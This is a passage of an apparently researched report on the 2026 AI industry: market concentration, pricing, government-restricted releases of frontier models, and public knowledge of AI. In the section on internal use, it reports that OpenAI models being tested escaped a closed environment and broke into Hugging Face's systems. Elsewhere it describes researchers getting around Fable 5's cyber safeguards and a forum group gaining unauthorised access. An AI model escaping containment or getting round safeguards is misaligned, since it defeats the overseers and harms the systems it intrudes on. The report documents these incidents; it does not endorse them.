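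The index did move in 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI gained share and Google lost more than half of its own. It reached the level of a market split equally among about 2.5 firms. The smaller firms can barely affect the index because they hold only 5% of the market between them. Menlo's interest in Anthropic is a reason for caution about the exact shares, but the index would exceed the US threshold of 1,800 even if Anthropic and OpenAI had 35% each and all the others were tiny.

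### Why OpenRouter looks so different

Akimitsu's index of about 1,150 for model usage comes from OpenRouter's data. On 20 July 2026, the day Akimitsu measured, the largest developer had 19% of usage and no other reached 16%. Chinese open-weight models had about 66% and American developers 33%. 吕 (2026) reports in *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* that by 1 November, Chinese models had processed more tokens than American ones for 27 weeks in a row.

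These shares are based on token counts, so a cheap token counts as much as an expensive one. Open-weight models handled 73% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 9 November, but closed models received nearly three-quarters of the spending. Closed models' tokens therefore cost about eight times as much on average. An index based on spending would give the American labs much more weight and would probably be higher.

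OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. A router is most useful to someone who wants to compare models, switch between them or save money, and least useful to a company that has chosen a single lab. Agents sent 79% of the tokens in November. The average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for requests from ordinary users, because agents reread the same instructions and files at every step.

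Most business use never passes through OpenRouter. Its data exclude requests sent directly to labs or through the large cloud companies, as well as chatbot subscriptions and open-weight models that companies run themselves. Menlo estimates that US companies use about 2,900 trillion tokens a month on open-weight models, or 19% of their total, which implies about 15,000 trillion for all models. OpenRouter was processing about 700 trillion a month in the autumn, about 5% of that amount.

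Among the US companies in Menlo's survey, Chinese models account for 89% of spending on open-weight models, up from roughly 10% of open-weight usage in 2025. But open-weight models account for only 4% of spending on all models, so the Chinese share of the total is about 3.6%.

Use of open-weight models may be rising quickly. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that their share of the tokens used by customers of the data company Databricks rose from 7.3% to 30.9% between July and November. This figure is second-hand and covers one company's customers, so it is weak evidence about businesses in general.

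Spending on open-weight models is also concentrated in a few developers. Kimi, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has 61%, DeepSeek 15%, GLM 11%, Meta's Llama 7% and Qwen 3%, which gives a concentration index of about 4,100. That is as high as the index for all models, but Moonshot cannot cut off a company that uses Kimi through an independent host, and any host that raises its price has to compete with others selling the same model.

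### Consumers

Anthropic leads in Menlo's business figures, but OpenAI leads the consumer market. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that 44% had used OpenAI's ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Anthropic's Claude.

These percentages measure how many adults have used each product. One person can use several, so the percentages are not market shares, and squaring them would not give a meaningful index of concentration. Including 3% for Character.ai, they add up to 116%, although only 49% of adults had used any chatbot. The average chatbot user had therefore tried about 2.4 of the seven products. Someone who tried a chatbot once also counts the same as someone who uses it all day.

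About nine in ten American chatbot users have used ChatGPT, which is strong evidence that OpenAI leads in familiarity. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI has power over those users, since most of them seem to have tried an alternative. Many people also get AI answers without choosing a chatbot. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which gives search companies a route to users that independent labs lack.

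### How easily customers switch

Few businesses change their model provider. heise's *Changing of the guard* reports that only 11% of businesses in Menlo's mid-2025 survey had done so in the previous year. About two-thirds had moved to a newer model without changing provider, and 23% had kept the same model.

Market shares can still change quickly because much of the spending is new. Menlo estimates that business spending on AI grew 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026. A supplier that kept every customer and doubled its sales would have lost 63% of its share. Google's sales may therefore have risen even though its share fell from 21% to 9%.

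Most large companies also buy from several labs. Andreessen Horowitz found that 81% used or were testing at least three families of models, up from 68% in less than a year. OpenAI's models were in regular use at 78% of the companies and Anthropic's at 44%, so at least 22% used both. Those companies can move some of their work from one lab to the other without signing a new contract, which limits what either lab can charge.

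Wang and colleagues report that switching costs are rising. Many companies still run older OpenAI models because they adopted them early and the models work well enough. Agents may increase these costs, because a company that builds on a lab's platform has to rebuild more when it leaves. Marshall found that 69% of the companies using OpenAI's agent platform had made it their main one, compared with 38% for Anthropic's. OpenAI may therefore be more likely to keep its agent customers, even if Anthropic sells more tokens.

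Businesses also seem to care more about performance than they used to. The share giving performance as a reason for switching rose from 42% in Menlo's 2024 survey, quoted by Willison (2024), to 61% a year later, while the share giving price fell from 44% to 36%. When customers care more about performance, a lab with a better model can charge more, but it can also lose them sooner when a competitor overtakes it.

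### What prices show

The average price on OpenRouter fell 84% between early January and late November 2026, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens. Most of the fall came from changes in what customers bought, which did not require developers to cut any model's list price, so the fall alone does not rule out market power. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives OpenRouter's breakdown. Caching, which lets customers pay less for text the model has already processed, accounted for 33% of the fall. The move to cheaper open-weight models accounted for 28%, and a larger proportion of input tokens, which cost less than output tokens, accounted for 16%.

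Prices for open and closed models have moved very differently among US companies. Menlo reports that open-weight tokens fell to about 30% of their previous price in a year, reaching $0.13 per million, while closed ones averaged $0.70. The earlier closed price follows from Menlo's market shares. In September 2025 open-weight models had 11% of tokens and 6% of spending, so the price of a closed token relative to an open one was:

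(94 ÷ 89) ÷ (6 ÷ 11) ≈ 1.9

Open-weight tokens then cost about $0.43 per million, which implies a price of about $0.83 for closed ones. Closed tokens had become about 15% cheaper, while open ones had become 70% cheaper. The 15% is approximate because Menlo rounds its shares, but rounding can't explain so large a difference.

Closed labs kept their prices up without losing much business. Their share of tokens fell from 89% to 81%, but their share of spending rose from 94% to 96%. The clearest case is Anthropic, which earned more from tokens in July 2026 than any competitor despite charging the most, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. In Ramp's data, Anthropic's Fable 5 accounted for 6% of tokens and 11.4% of spending, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 25% of tokens and 23% of spending. Customers therefore paid about twice as much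 per token for Fable 5 as for Sol.

Better quality explains some of this premium. The average closed-model token in 2026 also came from a stronger model than in 2025, so customers got more for a similar price. But market power seems to play some part, because by SemiAnalysis's figures Anthropic earns more than three times the cost of providing its compute. Part of that margin has to pay for training the next model, and a shortage of compute may be keeping prices high for now.

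## Restricted release and government approval of users

In 2026 a customer willing to pay a frontier lab's prices could be refused its strongest model. In April, Anthropic became the first to hold a model back, and by late June the US government was influencing who could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The main reason was cybersecurity. The new models could find and exploit flaws in widely used software better than all but the most skilled human experts.

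### Anthropic chooses its users

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners: the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft; the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; and Apple, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and promised up to $100 million in credits, an average of up to about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organisations.

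No law required this arrangement. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general sale and chose the members itself. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that a small group from a private online forum gained unauthorised access on the day of the announcement.

By the end of April Anthropic wanted to admit about 70 more organisations, for a total of about 120, and the White House objected. Officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of Mythos, including at the National Security Agency (NSA). David Sacks, who advises the president on technology, was among those who thought Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic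 told reporters that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

The officials' doubts were reasonable, since Anthropic ran short of compute later in the year and paid high prices for short-term capacity. It is much less certain that 70 more customers would have slowed the NSA.

The White House's objection was not a legal order. On 2 June, about five weeks later, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, twice as many as the White House had opposed adding. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions several weeks of close collaboration with the government beforehand, so officials had probably dropped their objection.

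OpenAI, by contrast, sold its GPT-5.5 model to everyone. It gave security researchers and organisations that passed its vetting a version with fewer safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. OpenAI's programme for these users is called Daybreak.

### The June executive order

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on the day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order applies to "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

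The order directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and work with the government to select those partners. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House did not publish it.

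The 30-day limit applies only to the time before trusted partners receive the model. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have it before the public does. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

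Ten days after the order, the government used a compulsory power. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that blocked risky requests about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to an older model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, whether in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

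The Commerce Department issued the directive, citing national security authorities. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called it an escalation in the use of export controls to keep foreign nationals from frontier models.

The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors and suppliers, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

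Anthropic denies this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It says the technique led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. It also says every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risks beyond those of other public models. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic, but the government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so its case is hard to assess.

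On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. Quartz reported that there were roughly 100 of these organisations. Once vetted, they regained access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than the public version, before the public version was restored.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt reports of serious ways around its safeguards, and compute for testing. It also trained a new filter that in over 99% of cases blocks the technique Amazon reported. The filter also stops more of ordinary users' harmless coding requests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

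### GPT-5.6 Sol and Gold Eagle

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. About 20 customers could use it at first. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and had told the government who was taking part. O'Brien reports that the administration approved the customers.

OpenAI complied with the government's request but argued that such a process should not become the long-term default. It cited no law or order that compelled it to comply, but the Fable 5 directive was only two weeks old, which must have made the request harder to refuse. OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release, according to Quartz (2026).

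In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies deal with software flaws. The June order had called for such a body. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now also deciding which organisations could use the latest models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* took this to mean that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists.

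A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that decisions about their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The order supports the official's account, since it gives the clearinghouse no part in choosing users and its separate provision on trusted partners is voluntary. But OpenAI changed its plans for releasing GPT-5.6 Sol when the government asked, which fits CNBC's account better. Both accounts could be accurate if companies treat a White House request as an instruction.

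The selection process remained unclear. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that companies were eager to join the "trusted partner" programme, which gives members access to advanced models before the public, but that people outside the administration were confused about it.

### Access tiers since September

OpenAI imposed the next major restriction under its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra, and it delayed the release to strengthen its safeguards. A model at the "Critical" level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company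 had "voluntarily informed the administration".

GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September. Selected organisations in the Daybreak programme got it first, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the standard version reviews and repairs code but refuses more advanced security work. OpenAI reserves that work for a small group of testers at first, and then for members of a vetted tier called Daybreak Blue, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

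Anthropic has a similar arrangement. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, Claude Fable 5.1 has been on general sale since 1 September, but only vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards.

Google had also limited Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users when the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it first on 28 October. It is unclear whether the government had any part in limiting access, or when Google opened the model more widely.

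In December 2026, any paying customer can use the standard versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest public models, now Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Under the terms both companies set in September, customers who want looser cyber safeguards must pass vetting. The June export controls no longer apply, though their removal does not prevent the Commerce Department from imposing new ones.

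### How long other customers waited

The table gives the time between a model's release to selected outside users and its release to any paying customer.

| Model | First selected users | Any paying customer | Wait | Who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | still restricted on 1 September | at least 147 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | no restricted stage | 9 June | none, then 19 days offline | US government |
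| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | still restricted on 1 September | at least 84 days | Anthropic, and for two weeks the US government |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard version | 3 September | promised within days | a few days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, advanced security work | September | vetted users only | no end date | OpenAI |

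Most customers missed less than the first row suggests. Fable 5, a model of the same class, became publicly available 63 days after Mythos Preview, or 85 days after it if one counts to Fable 5's return on 1 July. For work unrelated to cybersecurity or biology, the public was therefore two to three months behind Glasswing's members, somewhat less than the four-month gap between the best open-weight models and closed ones in early 2026.

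The public's wait for a general-purpose model then fell to 13 days for GPT-5.6 Sol and a few days for Astra. A plausible reason is that a lab no longer has to withhold the whole model once it can block dangerous requests separately, but three cases with different causes are too few to establish a trend. The restrictions on advanced security work have lasted much longer, and neither company has announced a date for ending them.

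The table also leaves out time when no outside customer had the model, which is partly why Astra's wait is short. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing its concerns and spent part of that time strengthening safeguards.

### Time for repairs

Anthropic's main argument for restricting Mythos is that defenders need a head start. It predicted in June that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Organisations with early access can repair their software before then. Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, agreed that the restriction was necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project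 Glasswing*).

A head start helps only if the flaws are then fixed, and Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and fixing them is now the bottleneck. Membership is also limited. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members in June, roughly one in a thousand of that number. Everyone else benefits only when a member repairs software they use.

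The head start may also have been shorter than Anthropic expected. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of cyber capability, and the public could buy Sol 93 days after Mythos Preview appeared. However, OpenAI sold Sol with safeguards, so attackers did not gain access to all of its capabilities.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that US officials, allies and leading AI companies also fear that frontier models could speed up the development of biological weapons. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, but there is no comparably quick way to protect a population from a new disease, so a few months' head start would achieve little. The concern therefore supports lasting limits on particular requests more than delaying a whole model.

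### Insiders, secrecy and foreign users

Selective access can also distort competition. Axios describes the two labs as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because access to models now gives companies an advantage that once came mainly from talent, data and infrastructure. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had it from the first day, while competing security companies outside the programme could not use it.

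Five of the 11 launch partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and Nvidia, also provide compute or chips that Anthropic uses. Early access therefore went partly to companies already powerful elsewhere in the industry. Anthropic says it chose partners because attacks on their software could be catastrophic, and in June it added organisations in power, water and healthcare. The risk of such attacks is a good reason to include large technology companies, since so many people depend on their software, but these companies still gain a commercial advantage from early access.

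Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that government officials were deciding company by company who could use a new model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The White House says participation is voluntary. That answer is weak for Fable 5, because Anthropic withdrew the model under a legal directive. It is stronger for Astra, which OpenAI delayed under its own policy.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. This position is narrower than Trahan's criticism might suggest. Anthropic also warned that applying the standard used against Fable 5 to every lab would halt almost all new releases, because users can get around any current model's safeguards to some extent.

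Foreign users had the least protection. The June directive named them, and when Mythos 5 returned, it went first to US organisations while Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing's international members. Stamos argued that blocking Fable 5 would hurt the United States in its competition with China. But when the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for selected partners, its spokesman, Benno Kass, described the previous two weeks' work as both protecting security and keeping the country in the lead.

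Sacks, who had conceded that there was "some truth" in Anthropic's warnings about Mythos, became more critical in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one benchmark. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. One benchmark is little evidence that American restrictions helped Moonshot catch up, but it does suggest that foreign customers would have an alternative if American models became unreliable.

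### Use inside the labs

A lab's own staff can use a model before the government, trusted partners or customers can. In 2026 this gap was at least as long as the public's wait for some models, but labs do not regularly publish the dates needed to measure it.

Astra offers the best evidence of the gap between a model's internal use and its release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced a pause in internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the company's stricter security rules. OpenAI was therefore already using Astra internally at least 27 days before releasing it. The actual gap was longer, because OpenAI had also paused some of Astra's training after a security incident in July. Some of this internal activity was training and testing, so the 27 days do not show how long employees had used Astra for ordinary work.

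OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, six days before the first version reached any customer. A lab may be well on the way to a better model by the time the public can buy its current best one.

Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which a lab's best model helps build the next one, which is why internal use matters for concentration. OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training, the first time it had done so.

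Internal use also carries risks that restricted release cannot address. In the July incident, OpenAI models being tested escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the website for sharing models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of Astra with tools, and estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute involved.

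The June order barely covers this stage. A developer can ask the government to assess a model still under development, but the access period depends on when the developer plans to release it to trusted partners. A lab that kept a model for its own use would have no such date, and the order would not require it to tell anyone that the model existed.

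## What the public knows about AI and who controls it

Almost every American adult has heard of AI, and about half use a chatbot. Neither fact shows whether people know what AI can do, or that five companies own most of the world's AI compute. Surveys of "public understanding" cover several different things:

| What a survey measures | Typical question | Is there a right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | How much have you heard about AI? | No |
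| Use | Do you use a chatbot? | Yes, but only the respondent knows it |
| Beliefs about capability | Can AI do this task as well as a professional? | Yes, though it changes as models improve |
| Knowledge of control | Which company owns the most AI chips? | Yes |
| Attitude | Do you trust AI companies? | No |

High awareness or heavy use of AI is weak evidence that people understand who controls it. Someone can use ChatGPT every day without knowing whose data centres it runs in, and a retired engineer who has never opened a chatbot may follow the chip industry closely.

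### Awareness

Since 2022, Pew Research Center has asked US adults how much they have heard or read about AI.

| Year | A lot | A little | At least a little |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% | 59% | 85% |
| 2023 | 33% | 56% | 90% |
| 2024 | 40% | 53% | 94% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 95% |
| 2026 | 48% | 48% | 96% |

The share who had heard a lot about AI rose by seven points from each survey to the next until 2025, then by one point in 2026. The last two surveys, on 9–15 June 2025 and 17–23 February 2026, were only eight months apart, and their figures are not strictly comparable because Pew dropped a short introduction to the question in 2026.

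The share of adults who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026.

People also judge for themselves what counts as "a lot", and as AI takes up more of the news, they may expect to have heard more before they choose that answer. Answers also differ widely by age. Stanford HAI reports that 62% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about AI in 2025, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over.

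In 2026 Pew asked for the first time what technology comes to mind when people think of AI. Chatbots came first, at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%, images and videos at 7%, and generative AI and language models at 6%. Pew listed every type of answer given by at least 3% of people, and none concerned chips or data centres. This suggests that most people think of AI as a product on a screen, but the question measures associations, so it can't show that people are unaware of the hardware.

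People's ratings of their own understanding are not much better evidence. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. About 68% agreed that they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only 53% said they knew which types of products and services use it. At least 15% of respondents therefore claimed to understand AI well without claiming to know which types of products and services use it.

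### Use

Chatbot use in the United States rose from 33% of adults in the summer of 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center. Pew also changed this question in 2026. Before then, it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had *ever* used one. Someone who had tried a chatbot once and given up would have said yes, but might not have counted as a user in 2026, so the real growth could be larger than 16 points.

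*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults surveyed by Elon University in May had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. This is 16 points above Pew's figure, even though weekly use should be lower than use at any frequency. Three months of growth is unlikely to explain the gap, and most of it probably comes from the wording of the questions or the choice of respondents. Both surveys show rapid growth, but the level of use is uncertain.

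Workers in several emerging economies use AI more than American workers do. In a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, 58% of employees used AI at work at least semi-regularly in 2025. The figure was above 80% in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and about half in most of Europe and North America. Stanford HAI warns that online surveys like this one overrepresent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies.

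People can also use AI without noticing. In Pew's 2026 survey, 36% of US adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, but they could count only the occasions they recognised. One in ten did not know whether they had read an AI summary in search results.

Avoiding chatbots does not necessarily mean knowing little about them. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, while fewer than a third cited not knowing how to use one.

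### Beliefs about what AI can do

In June, Anthropic (2026) published the first results of its Public Record, a survey series on Americans' views of AI. In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov had asked 51,993 people aged 16 and over how well AI could perform 14 workplace tasks. For research, 75% thought AI was at least as good as humans. The lowest figure was 44%, for service and support.

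Anthropic published no test results that would show whether these answers were right. Someone who overrated AI in late 2025 might also be right a year later without having learned anything, because the models had improved.

For Anthropic's next study, *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put mostly the same questions to US adults and Anthropic staff in August 2026. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives the samples as 10,980 adults from an online panel and 1,334 employees from every department. The researchers asked when AI could do each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, as well as a skilled professional.

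The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but they had very different expectations and experiences:

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | over half |
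| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The two middle rows cover only adults with jobs, and the last covers only adults who use AI at work.

The public and employees who use the models daily broadly agree on what AI can do now, which weakens the claim that public understanding lags behind AI. If most people had an outdated picture of today's models, their answers should have differed from the employees' answers. The groups differ mainly on how fast AI will improve and how much time it saves. The claim is therefore more plausible about AI's future than about its current abilities, and even then it holds only if the employees turn out to be right.

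Anthropic's staff have good reasons to expect more. They can see unreleased models and have watched AI change their own work. But they also chose to join a company that expects rapid progress, and they have an interest in its success. Their larger time savings may partly reflect the kind of work they do, since AI is especially useful for writing software.

Agreement with the staff doesn't prove that the public is well informed, either. Suppose 60% of each group thinks AI can already do a certain task. If it can, 40% of each group is wrong.

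The public survey's method may also have made the two groups' answers look more similar. The panel left out people who do not use the internet. Between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers removed those answers. Including them would have lowered the share of adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

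Public expectations may be catching up. In a repeat of the survey in September, 44% of 7,613 adults expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, which is fairly direct evidence that many people had underestimated the pace.

Experts outside Anthropic also tend to expect faster progress than the public does. The 2026 AI Index from Stanford HAI compares the two groups using 68 forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute. On questions about capability, the public's forecasts matched the experts' in only 9% of cases. When they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. But the public thought some advances were more likely than the experts did, such as AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, one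 of seven famous problems in mathematics.

The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. The AI Index's opening summary gives the experts' figure as 80%, but this is probably a misprint, since the main text gives 18% and a gap of 8.2 points between experts and the public.

The widest differences in the AI Index concern whether AI will do good. It cites Pew surveys from 2024 of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, who were authors or speakers at AI conferences:

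| Area where AI will have a positive effect over 20 years | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| The economy | 21% | 69% |
| Medical care | 44% | 84% |
| Elections | 9% | 11% |

The 50-point gap on jobs does not measure public ignorance, because people who agree on what AI will be able to do could still disagree about whether the result is good. A warehouse worker may lose a job because of AI, for example, while an AI researcher may gain one.

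### Who owns and controls AI

A brief search found no survey in any country that tests whether people know who owns AI compute or controls the strongest models, though one may exist. The closest available evidence is about whether people recognise the companies' names.

Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, showed 2,187 registered US voters a list of companies in March and asked which they had heard of. At least 92% knew each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. The companies best known for AI did much worse, and recognition varied widely between groups:

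| Company | Had heard of it | Men's lead over women | Democrats' lead over Republicans | Lead of people with postgraduate degrees over those with high school or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 74% | 8.5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| Nvidia | 54% | 25.5 points | 7 points | 25 points |
| Anthropic | 47% | about 12 points | 20 points | 26 points |
| DeepSeek | 42% | about 12 points | 8 points | about 12 points |
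| xAI | 15% | about 12 points | no large gap | about 12 points |

The answers seem honest. The researchers added an invented company, Moros, and only 1.8% of voters claimed to have heard of it.

Nearly half of voters had not heard of Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Although 47% of voters had heard of Anthropic, only 6% of adults in Pew's February survey had used its product Claude. Many people probably knew the company's name from the news. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Department of Defense at the time, which may also explain the large gap between Democrats and Republicans.

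The four largest owners of AI compute, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, are household names because of search, software, shopping and social media. Someone could recognise all four without knowing that they own AI chips, or that Anthropic rents computing power from Google and Amazon. The list also left out Oracle, TSMC and ASML, so it can't show how well people know the companies further up the supply chain.

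Other polls give respondents information about ownership instead of testing whether they know it. The questionnaire for Epoch AI's *Polling the Public on AI Usage* describes ChatGPT as "OpenAI's chatbot" and Claude as "Anthropic's chatbot". This helps people identify the products they have used, but their answers cannot show whether they already knew which company made each product.

A proper test would ask separately who owns the chips, who trains the models and who can cut off access, because these are often different companies. It would also need to allow for guessing. If everyone who doesn't know the answer to a four-option question guesses at random, about a quarter of them will be right, so a result of 40% correct would mean that only about 20% knew the answer.

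### Trust and distrust

Polls on corporate power over AI mostly measure trust. In Anthropic's Public Record, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. By comparison, 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. In Pew's February survey, about six in ten adults lacked confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly.

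People can distrust AI companies because they have studied the industry, because they distrust large companies in general, or because they dislike one famous executive. A survey question about trust cannot separate these reasons.

Public confidence in AI regulation can change without any sign that people have learned more about AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, according to Pew Research Center, while the share among Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. The change from a Democratic to a Republican president in January 2025 explains these shifts better than new knowledge about AI, which would have given the two parties little reason to move in opposite directions.

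Familiarity with AI doesn't consistently make attitudes more positive or more negative either. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than older people do, yet they are more likely to expect AI to harm society. In Anthropic's survey, by contrast, people who used AI every day at work and at home trusted AI companies more than others did.

Overall concern about AI has barely changed as chatbot use has grown. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier, a difference that could be sampling error.

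In Ipsos's 2025 survey of 30 countries, about 48% of people trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data, and 79% thought companies should have to disclose their use of AI. Overall, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, but this varied widely between countries. It was 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia, but 39% in Great Britain, 32% in Japan and 31% in the United States, the lowest of all.

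Question wording matters here too. In spring 2025, 44% of Americans told Pew they trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, 13 points more than in the Ipsos survey from about the same time.

Pew also asked people in 25 countries about foreign regulators. A median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% the United States and 27% China. The US government has the most direct power over the leading labs, since most of them are American. The results do not show whether respondents knew this, because people who did may well still prefer a regulator with less power over the companies.

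## What companies must disclose and what outsiders can check

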